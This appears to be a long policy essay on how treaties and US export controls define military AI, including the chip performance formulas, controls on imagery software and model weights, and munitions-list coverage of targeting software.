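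The exclusion also favours rich countries. A 2002 Pentagon memo put the price of one SMArt shell at $50,000 to $60,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2017) reports that China, Russia and South Korea have said they can't afford to replace all their submunitions with "smart" ones.

The definition of cluster munitions reflected both the harm these weapons caused and the interests of the negotiating states. Germany, France and Sweden kept their sensor-fuzed shells. But Britain gave up a helicopter rocket it had fought hard to keep, and the M85 was banned too, so governments couldn't exempt a weapon just because they owned it.

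### What would carry over to AI

The purpose test works for chemicals because states had agreed to forbid almost every use of poison as a weapon, but they haven't agreed to forbid targeting. IHL allows armies to attack soldiers and military equipment, so a ban on software "intended for targeting" would prohibit a lawful activity, and few armed forces would accept it. A ban on software intended for attacks on civilians would add little, because such attacks are already war crimes. It would also miss the main danger of decision-support systems, because an officer who approves a name from Lavender after 20 seconds still intends to attack a militant.

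A purpose test becomes more useful once governments have chosen a use to forbid. If the United States and China turned their 2024 pledge into a treaty, they could ban any software intended to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, however it was built. Governments could also use a purpose test to impose duties, such as testing and record-keeping for all software intended to help choose a target or a weapon, or to estimate civilian harm. If, like the chemical weapons treaty, the rules applied regardless of production method, they would cover a hand-written formula for scoring suspects as well as a machine-learning model.

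They would have to be careful with exceptions. Even one that seems reasonable, such as an exception for "intelligence analysis," could exempt Lavender, the system that prompted the rule, because Israel describes it as a database for organizing intelligence. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took nineteen years to partly close a similar loophole.

Proving purpose would also be harder for AI than for chemicals. Several tonnes of nerve agent is too much to be for testing gas masks, but software is so easy to copy that the number of copies is little evidence of its purpose. The data a program uses and its connection to a weapon's controls would be better evidence, but armies keep both secret.

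Software inspectors would lack physical evidence too. After the Salisbury attack, an OPCW team collected samples from the victims and the surroundings, and several laboratories independently identified the agent. A bomb crater doesn't show whether a program recommended the target, so investigators would depend on the army's own records. Disarmament would also be harder to verify, because inspectors can watch a state destroy a chemical stockpile but can't be sure that a deleted program has no copies.

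Combining a general rule with a list for inspection is still attractive. The rule would cover new systems immediately, and governments would know from the list what to report. The list would have to name functions, such as ranking people as targets, because a list of particular models would be obsolete long before a 27-month amendment process could update it. Even then, governments that kept the Novichoks off a list to protect their intelligence sources might be just as unwilling to describe their targeting software.

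The cluster munitions treaty suggests a different approach for autonomous weapons, in which negotiators could start with a wide definition and make governments argue for each exclusion. Missile defences might qualify for exclusion if they fire only at incoming missiles, stay within a fixed area and let the crew stop them at any time. MacKay's Dublin draft required submunitions to engage targets "within a pre-defined area". The final treaty dropped those words, but they would suit a rule on autonomous weapons well.

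This would be harder for software that recommends targets. Negotiators in Dublin could connect technical features to civilian harm because people had counted the unexploded submunitions in Lebanon. Nobody has published comparable error rates for targeting software, so drafters don't know which features make it safer. They might settle for one that is easy to check, such as a button for human approval, which could protect civilians no better than the extra 600 grams.

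## Export controls on AI chips

The cluster munitions treaty separates legal from illegal weapons partly by the number and weight of their submunitions. Since October 2022 the United States has sorted AI chips in a similar way, by their performance. The chip rules are export controls, which the selling country imposes without the buyer's agreement. A company needs a licence from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a controlled chip to China.

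The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the controls partly by pointing to decision support. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of these rules, says China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics". Few binding rules mention military logistics. The chip rules limit access to hardware that an army's software might need, but they don't regulate what the software does. Their effect on targeting therefore depends on how much hardware targeting needs.

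BIS already had controls based on the buyer's intended use, but they were hard to apply to China. In the same document, it said that "military-civil fusion", a Chinese policy of removing barriers between civilian and defence research, made it harder to tell which items were meant for restricted uses. A performance limit avoids that problem because an exporter can usually tell from a data sheet whether a chip exceeds it.

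### How the formulas work

Under the 2022 rule, BIS controlled a chip if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, which matters because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results. It also had to score at least 4,800, where the score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it processes. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so the multiplication makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

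In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on data exchange and introduced two measures:

- Total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length
- Performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the die (the piece of silicon) in square millimetres

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, exporters use the highest score. Exporters do not count the extra speed gained by skipping zeros in the data.

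The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set two tiers of controls on chips. The stricter tier covers chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. The lower tier covers chips that score at least 2,400 but below 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The bureau allowed some exports of lower-tier chips to China if the exporter notified it first.

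The specifications below are Nvidia's published figures, except that those for the H20 come from press reports at its launch.

| | A100 | A800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillions of 16-bit operations per second | 312 | 312 | 148 | 990 |
| Total processing performance | 4,992 | 4,992 | 2,368 | about 15,800 |
| Die area | 826 mm² | 826 mm² | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 6.04 | 6.04 | 2.91 | about 19 |
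| Data exchange with other chips | 600 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Memory bandwidth | about 2,000 GB/s | about 2,000 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s |
| Meets the 2022 definition? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meets the 2023 definition? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

For the A100, 312 × 16 gives 4,992, and dividing that by 826 gives 6.04. For the H20, 148 × 16 gives 2,368, and dividing that by 814 gives 2.91.

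### Chips built to fall below the limits

Nvidia designed the A800 for China after the 2022 rule. The chip kept the A100's computing speed, but its links to other chips ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600, so it met only one of the rule's two conditions for control. BIS later acknowledged that some chips outside the 2022 definition could train AI models nearly as well as those it covered. Link speed made no difference under the 2023 rule, and the A800's score of 4,992 put it in the stricter tier.

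BIS added density to stop a different workaround, in which a buyer combines many small chips to match a large one. If a manufacturer cut the A100's design in half, each half would score 2,496, well below 4,800, but the 2023 rule would still cover it because its density would be 6.04. A quarter of an A100 would score 1,248 and fall outside the rule, although a buyer would need four times as many chips and more links between them.

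The thresholds don't cover the H20 because its processing power is low and its die is large. Its score is 32 points below the 2,400 at which the lower tier starts, and its performance density is below 3.2, the level at which that tier also covers chips with lower scores. If Nvidia had made the H20 1.4% faster, the lower tier would have covered it.

The formulas measure arithmetic but not memory, and the H20's memory is fast. Fast memory matters most for inference, which means running a finished model. For each word or part of a word that a typical language model writes, the chip reads the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned, from memory. If the weights fill 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second. Nvidia's H100 can read them only about 48 times a second, although it does nearly seven times as much arithmetic. The H100's arithmetic gives it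 the advantage again when there are many users at once, but the H20 was much better for running models than was apparent from its score.

BIS also tried to keep ordinary computer hardware out of the definition. The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, as long as they score below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,300, so exporting it to China required a licence. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower card, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700.

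### From worldwide licensing to H200 sales

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule. It kept the definition of the most powerful chips but required a licence to send them almost anywhere, and it added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes exceptions for 18 allied countries and for small amounts of computing power. The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule covered mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size". The objection about use applies to any performance limit, because a chip's speed doesn't depend on whether its use is civilian or military.

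The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, but BIS didn't formally rescind most of it until November 2026. In the meantime, exporters had to work out which older requirements survived. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* reports that BIS confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed a licence, as they had since 2023, to supply a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world.

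BIS restricted the H20 without changing the formula. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the government now required a licence to export the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August Trump announced that the government would take 15% of the revenue from the sales.

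On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25% fee, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had normally refused licences for such chips, but it now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The H200's total processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 limit and nearly seven times that of the H20.

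The January rule has conditions that earlier ones lacked. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia can't design a new one to fall just under the limits. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. An American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, which can confirm a chip's speed but not how the buyer will use it. The exporter has to certify that the sale doesn't breach the controls on military users and uses, and the buyer must screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

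### The rule in force in December 2026

The 2023 formulas still define which chips are controlled, but since 19 November 2026 another rule has covered what data centres do with those chips. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H100 could therefore rent thousands of them in another country. The new rule addressed this loophole, which came from the definition of "export" rather than the definition of a controlled chip.

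| What the rule looks at | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The chip | 2023 limits on performance and density | Licence needed for China, other countries under US arms embargoes, many further countries, and companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country |
| Applications to export to China | Performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | BIS considers each case if the exporter meets the conditions, and otherwise normally refuses |
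| The data centre | Provides more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance to customers from embargoed countries | Licence needed to supply controlled chips to it, anywhere in the world |
| The risk of diversion | Chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand | Licence needed, except for qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the data-centre control depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. The control also applies if a data centre that already has the chips later starts providing such customers with more computing power than the limit. The rule treats that change of use as a transfer, even if the chips' current holder took no part in the original sale. Data centres that were already exceeding the limit for Chinese companies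 have 90 days to obtain a licence.

The limit of 12,000,000 equals the computing power of about 760 H200s. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which are versions of the H100 with slower links between chips. A company renting just under 760 comparable chips could do the same work in about five months without the data centre crossing the limit. BIS adds up computing power across data centres only if they are linked to work as a unit, so a customer might rent below the limit in several unlinked places. That would be awkward for one large training run but would work well for running many copies of a finished model.

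### Sales, smuggling and Chinese capacity

The effect is clearest in Nvidia's sales. It sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in April 2025, even though the licence requirement began before the quarter ended. It sold none to customers in China in the next quarter, and only about $50 million worth in the quarter after that, when licences were available again. By then the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying the chip, so the $50 million figure doesn't reflect the effect of American policy alone.

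The H200 has had a similar reception. In January 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited a statement by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, that China was rejecting the chip. Later in the year, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The report relies on three unnamed people, but if it is accurate, staff were under pressure to approve sales they were supposed to review case by case.

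Estimates of smuggling vary widely. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million chips. Both figures are informed guesses at best, because smugglers' records aren't public. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) mentions reports that a company called Megaspeed made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

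DeepSeek's V3 is evidence both for and against the controls. DeepSeek trained it on the H800, which fell outside the 2022 definition for the same reason as the A800, and the model competed with leading American ones. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese developers seem to have had enough chips to stay close to the frontier, but fewer than they wanted.

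The November rule's effects are only beginning to show. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule, and expects that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. These figures are mostly about commercial companies and don't show how much computing power the Chinese armed forces have. That could be a small share of the country's total and still be enough for their purposes.

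### How much computing targeting needs

Software that scores people, as Lavender reportedly does, may need very little computing power. Lavender's size isn't public, but a similar program with a million parameters would perform about two million operations to score one person, and 4.6 trillion to score a population of 2.3 million. A laptop that performs 100 billion operations per second would finish in 46 seconds. Training the program with a hundred passes through the same records would take that laptop about four hours. Collecting the phone records is harder than the computing, and export controls on chips don't affect it.

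Recognising a vehicle from a drone takes more computing power, because the processor has to analyse video as it arrives, but still little by data-centre standards. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself using a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Nvidia sells the Jetson Orin family of small computers for robots and cameras. One mid-range version, the Orin NX, performs about 50 trillion 8-bit operations per second without skipping zeros, which gives it a total processing performance of about 400.

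| Military task | Possible hardware | Total processing performance | Do the 2023 chip limits cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of H200s | About 15,800 each | Yes |
| Running a large language model for a headquarters | A few H20s | 2,368 each | No, but the H20 has needed a licence for China since April 2025 |
| Recognising vehicles from a drone | One Orin NX | About 400 | No |
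| Scoring people from phone and location records | A laptop | About 3 | No |

The V2U is close to what the UN experts had in mind in paragraph 25, because it selects and attacks targets without a person's approval. Yet its processor scores a twelfth of the main chip limit. BIS could not lower the limit to include it without also controlling phones, cars and household robots, since a good phone scores a few hundred too. China can also make processors of this class itself.

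The chip limits could affect decision support through language models, which a headquarters might use to summarize intelligence reports or compare plans, much as the Pentagon used Claude. Training a leading model takes thousands of controlled chips, but running one takes far fewer, and a model with 70 gigabytes of weights fits on a single H20. An army that wanted thousands of copies reading intercepted messages all day would need many more chips, so a shortage would limit the scale of this work more than the army's ability to do it at all.

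### Rules that depend on the buyer and the use

American law does cover small processors under other provisions. The same 2022 rule added a low-level entry to the control list for chips, such as the Orin NX, that perform at least 8 trillion operations per second. The entry itself requires a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and not for China.

An older end-use control covers almost any modern processor. It applies to general-purpose microprocessors that perform at least 5 billion operations per second and handle numbers of 32 bits or more. On the scale BIS uses for AI chips, that is a score of 0.16, a thirty-thousandth of the 4,800 threshold. An exporter needs a licence if it knows, or has reason to know, that such a processor is for a military use or a military user in countries that include China and Russia. Because the rule also depends on the buyer, it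 covers a processor an army wants for target lists, maintenance forecasts or payroll, without defining any of those uses. In that respect, it is the broadest binding control on military AI hardware described here.

End-user controls add restrictions on particular companies. The Entity List names organisations that can receive some or all American goods only under a licence, and BIS has used it for Chinese supercomputing centres with military ties. A listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it then suspended that change from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

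Sanctions on Russia are stricter because they depend mainly on the destination. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence to send Russia anything on the American control list, including the small processors in the low-level entry. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also maintain a joint list of goods that Russia needs for its weapons, with ordinary integrated circuits in the highest category. The rules already covered the processor in the V2U, but Russia obtained it anyway.

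That failure had little to do with definitions. A distributor can lawfully sell a Jetson module to a Chinese electronics firm, which builds it into a minicomputer and sells it to a trader. American law forbids the trader to send it to Russia, but American courts may be unable to reach the trader, and nobody can track every module that sells for a few hundred dollars. A control based on use also depends on what the seller knows about that use, which gives a careless seller a reason not to ask. Data-centre chips are easier to track, although smugglers have evidently moved many of them too.

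### Frontier training as the standard

Defenders of the chip controls can answer that BIS never meant them to stop drones from recognising tanks. In the 2023 rule, BIS says it revised the formulas "to ensure ICs for AI training are controlled" (ICs are integrated circuits, or chips), and the exemption for hardware outside data centres shows that it deliberately left small processors alone. Defenders can therefore argue that the controls should be judged by whether they slow China's development of the most advanced models, and that other rules can deal with the rest.

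This is mostly right about the thresholds, since a limit on data-centre chips shouldn't be judged a failure for not covering a part the size of a bank card. But the Bureau of Industry and Security also listed "automatic target recognition" and battlefield decision-making among the military uses of frontier models that concerned it. Frontier models plausibly matter for battlefield decisions, because planning and intelligence analysis benefit from the most capable models. The case is weaker for target recognition, which small models already do. A frontier model could still help indirectly, by labelling training images or writing a drone's software, but nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

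The controls still have an uneven record of slowing frontier training. The A800 and H800 stayed legal for about a year after the first rule, and Chinese companies could rent controlled chips abroad for four years. Better definitions dealt with the first problem and reduced the second. The H200 is a different case because the definition covers it, but the government chose to license it. Kessler justified the decision by saying that sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Keeping Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia may benefit the United States, but that commercial and strategic aim competes with slowing their training.

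The ban on military use in H200 licences is meant to reconcile the two aims. It restricts who uses the chips, which is easier to check than where their output goes. A civilian company could train a model on licensed H200s, and the Chinese armed forces could later copy the finished weights to their own computers without obtaining any of the chips.

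## Export controls on software and model weights

Limits on chips can't stop anyone from copying a finished program or a trained model, so governments have also tried to control software and model weights directly. Software is harder to define than a chip, which has a measurable speed, because much the same code can appear in a spying tool and an antivirus program. Export rules usually describe what the software does and cover only software "specially designed" for that function, which excludes most general-purpose programs.

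The Congressional Research Service (2018) divides American export controls into dual-use, munitions and nuclear controls. BIS keeps the dual-use list, and the State Department keeps the munitions list. Much of the dual-use list follows the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 governments that agree by consensus which weapons and dual-use items to control. The group includes Russia but not China. The law firm Wiggin and Dana points out that the group's lists have no legal force in the United States until an American agency writes them into its own rules.

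### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the Wassenaar members added an entry to their control list aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a device's protections. To meet the definition, the software also had to extract or change data, or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

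The entry controlled products for making and using intrusion software, but not the software itself, since that could have turned anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop into an exporter. The American proposal in the Federal Register described the controlled products as items specially designed for "the generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. A related entry covered the know-how for developing intrusion software.

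Security researchers thought the definition described their own work. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes a short piece of code, called an exploit, to prove that an attacker could use the flaw. An exploit may do what the definition describes, and explaining the exploit to a foreign software company could count as exporting know-how. According to Wiggin and Dana, the rule that BIS proposed in May 2015 would have required Americans to get a licence in most cases before sharing such know-how with a foreign person. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that its wording was vague and too broad and would damage American cyber-defence companies.

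Part of the problem was how the United States proposed to apply the definition. The digital rights group EFF argued that Britain's version of the controls did not cover vulnerability reporting or fuzzing, in which testers feed a program unusual inputs to make it fail. The American version could be read to cover both. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) disagreed with the critics, saying that the controls did not restrict research into exploits, or even their sale. That is a fair reading of the entries on products, but the entry on know-how was still a problem, because it is hard to explain an exploit without explaining how to write one. The uncertainty also affected a hacking contest in Japan, which its organisers dropped because licences were too complicated to obtain in time, according to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep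 U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*.

The United States shelved its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members replaced "operation" and "communication with" with the narrower "command and control", and excluded software that does nothing but install updates with the owner's permission. They also exempted the exchange of know-how for reporting vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. The American version took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry.

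The members kept their technical definition of intrusion software but exempted legitimate activities. Spyware and security research use the same techniques, so a better technical definition would probably not have separated them. Target recognition poses the same problem, since a program that finds trucks in satellite images could serve an artillery unit or a relief agency.

### Software that finds objects in satellite images

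In January 2020 BIS introduced a rare export control on AI that can find targets. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to send certain software anywhere except Canada. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points that record the shape of a surface). The software also had to do all of the following:

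1. Give users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore.
2. Adjust the examples of the object to a standard scale, colour and rotation.
3. Train the network on both kinds of example.
4. Find objects in new images by matching their "rotational pattern" with that of the examples.

An ordinary open-source toolkit for image recognition, which programmers use by writing code, would not meet this definition.

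| Requirement | Ordinary toolkit | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Specially designed for geospatial imagery and point clouds | Works on any images, from X-rays to pets | No |
| Graphical interface for marking objects | Users normally label images in a separate program | Usually not |
| Standard scale, colour and rotation | Possible, but developers often add random rotations instead, so that the network learns to ignore them | Sometimes |
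| Trains a deep convolutional network | One of its main uses | Yes |
| Matches rotational patterns | The network compares features it has learned | Usually not |

Because software had to meet all the requirements to be controlled, a developer could escape the control by removing the graphical interface or using a different type of neural network. The control also applied only to software that trains a network, so it would not have covered an army's purchase of a finished vehicle-spotting program with no training function.

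A law firm quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Recently Released Export Control Signals BIS Intent to Narrowly Control Emerging Tech* (2020) expected the term "specially designed" to limit such controls to "small slivers of technology". This narrowness is easier to defend if the rule was never meant as a general control on AI. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) explains that BIS was still studying what a general control should cover and had put the imagery software in a temporary category. Items stay in that category for a year, and BIS can extend this period twice if the United States has asked its partners to adopt the control too.

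The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar members, but they held no formal meeting in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control for the second time, to 6 January 2023. A further extension would have required a published notice and a formal finding by the head of the bureau that it served national security or foreign policy.

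The control appears to have lapsed on that date. The January 2025 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of temporary controls, still listed 6 January 2023 as the expiry date and showed no amendment after the 2022 extension. A copy that CustomsMobile last checked in June 2026 showed the same. BIS could have moved the software to a permanent entry, but the table doesn't mention one. If it did not, the software became "EAR99", the class for items that American export law covers but that are not on any control list, which exporters can send to most buyers without a licence.

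### Model weights above 10^26 operations

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 created an export control entry, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A closed model is one whose developer doesn't publish its weights.

The rule exempted all models with published weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg add that it also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training compute was above the threshold. The control would therefore have covered fewer models as open ones improved, which makes sense because a licence requirement achieves little if the buyer can download something better for free. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also export controlled weights without a licence, except to countries under an arms embargo.

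The exempt models may be good enough for military use. In 2024 researchers from institutions including China's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a chatbot for military intelligence work. They had built it on a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which took less than a hundredth of the threshold of 10^26 operations to train. The rule would not have covered that version of Llama, because it was below the threshold and its weights were open. BIS could have lowered the threshold, but that would not have restricted a model anyone could download.

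The entry would also have affected cloud companies. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule presumed some cloud services for training models would lead to an unauthorised export of the resulting weights. A cloud company would therefore have had to refuse some Chinese customers, even though no chip would have crossed a border.

None of this took effect in practice. According to the GAO, a congressional watchdog, companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS had dropped it by then. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On 19 November 2026, BIS formally deleted entry 4E091, as Morrison Foerster confirms, without creating another entry for model weights.

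The closest thing to a replacement is the control on rented data centres in the same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops and social media, because BIS thinks they pose less of a threat. A program that ranks suspects can use similar methods to one that ranks products, so the exemption's scope depends heavily on the word "commercial".

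### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted two models without any general definition of which models to control. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to give foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026), Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

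BIS can send a company a letter of this kind to tell it that a particular transaction needs a licence. If the letter names a model, the developer can't avoid the restriction by redesigning the model to stay below a threshold. But other companies can't tell from such a letter whether their own models will be restricted next. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet restricted nearly all foreigners and didn't explain what military use the models had.

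Using a hosted model probably isn't an export either, because the user receives answers but never obtains the weights. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and had written that potential access alone doesn't release a technology. The government could reply that a rival can train its own model on a large number of these answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this with reconstructing a program's source code from its executable version, which is also possible but laborious. American rules don't treat giving the executable version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The comparison seems sound, and it suggests that Commerce had a much stronger case for controlling the weights than for controlling conversations with the model.

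By August the administration was relying on a less formal arrangement, a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. It had reportedly finished the framework but not published it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that the framework exempted open-weight models, but that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding them. Reviewing an open model before release could at least catch problems in time, because no control can retrieve the weights once they are published.

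In December 2026 the American control list had no entry for model weights. Sending unpublished weights abroad was probably still an export, and rules on particular buyers and uses could require a licence for it.

### Targeting software on the munitions lists

The record of these three definitions may suggest that export law misses military AI, but munitions lists have covered targeting software for decades. The Wassenaar munitions list, which the European Union and Britain largely copy, includes weapon control systems and equipment for acquiring, identifying and tracking targets, if it is specially designed for military use. It also covers the following software:

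- Software specially designed or modified to operate or maintain listed military equipment.
- Software specially designed for military use in command, communications, control and intelligence.
- Software specially designed for military use in simulating weapons or operational scenarios.
- Software for determining the effects of conventional, nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

These entries apply to software regardless of whether it uses AI, and they cover much of what the autonomous weapons talks leave out. A program written for an army headquarters to list targets is command and intelligence software, whether or not a person approves each target. The entry on maintenance covers some logistics software, such as a program written to predict failures in a particular fighter aircraft.

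The American munitions list is worded differently but covers many of the same items. It includes fire-control systems, which aim and fire weapons, and radar that can recognise a target by its structure, for example by telling a tank from a car. It also includes command systems specially designed to network or use certain listed weapons, and software directly related to listed items.

A company needs government permission to export a listed item, in many cases even to an ally. EU governments must refuse permission if there is a clear risk that the buyer would use the item to commit serious violations of international humanitarian law, so they have a legal reason to look at how a foreign army chooses its targets.

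### What "specially designed" requires

The Wassenaar members never agreed on a definition of "specially designed", and the United States adopted its own in 2013. The first of its two steps provisionally covers any item whose development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the function or performance that the list describes, as well as any software for use in or with a listed weapon.

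The second step releases some of these items, including software with the same function and performance as software already in production for an unlisted product. It also releases software that its developers made knowing it was for both listed and unlisted products, or made for general purposes with no particular product in mind. A company that relies on its developers' intentions needs documents from the time of development to prove them.

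| Software | On a munitions list? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fire-control program for a missile battery | Yes | Specially designed to operate a weapon |
| Target-listing program written for an army headquarters | Yes on the Wassenaar list, probably on the American one | Built for military command and intelligence |
| Failure-prediction program written for one fighter aircraft | Yes | Specially designed to maintain military equipment |
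| Commercial data platform that an army sets up to list targets | Often not | Developed for civilian customers too |
| General language model that recommends targets | Probably not | Developed for no particular product |
| Stock-forecasting program also sold to supermarkets | No | Developed for civilian customers too |

The difference between the second and fourth rows matters most for decision-support systems. Suppose a company develops a platform that combines shipping records, sensor data and maps, and sells it to ports and armies. An army connects its drone footage and uses the platform to produce target lists. The platform may then do the same job as a program built for military use. But the test depends on how the developers made the software, so the platform may stay off the munitions list.

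The exemption has limits. If the company writes an extra module that matches targets to bombs, the list may cover that module even if it doesn't cover the platform. The list could also cover a language model retrained for targeting, for the same reason. American law also controls "defense services", so a company's engineers may need a licence to help a foreign army connect a commercial program to a listed weapon. But if the army's own programmers do the work, the original commercial product may be the only thing to license.

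This seems a reasonable way to protect ordinary trade, because a database company shouldn't need a weapons licence just because armies also use databases. It works less well for decision-support software as armed forces buy more commercial software and adapt it themselves. The lists work best for software written for a weapon or a headquarters, which used to be the normal way to build such systems.

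### Military buyers and a state's own use

End-use controls can cover some of the commercial software that the munitions lists leave out. Since 2020, American rules have defined "military end use" to include anything that supports or contributes to the operation of military items (Federal Register, 2020). The definition also covers maintenance and repair, so it includes logistics. BIS normally refuses licences for such uses in the countries covered, including China.

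But for China, the 2020 rule applied only to items on a particular list, which includes common encryption software but not EAR99 items. A data platform might therefore need a licence because it encrypts its traffic. The imagery software that BIS once controlled worldwide, if it is now EAR99, could be sold to an ordinary Chinese army unit without one. The military intelligence rule, which the letter to Anthropic cited, covers any item under American export law. A program like Lavender would need a licence before it could be sold to a Chinese military intelligence unit, no matter how its developers had designed it.

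These rules don't apply to published software. They also mainly cover exports to rivals of the United States, so an American company can usually sell unlisted software to an allied army without anyone reviewing how that army selects targets.

Export law doesn't restrict how a state uses its own software at home. Israel needed no export licence to use Lavender in Gaza if its own intelligence service built the program, and export controls don't limit how American officers use Maven. The only exception to the 2020 imagery control was for shipments by or to the US government.

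A supplier can sometimes impose a limit that export law doesn't. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reports that the military had stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft relied on its terms of service, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

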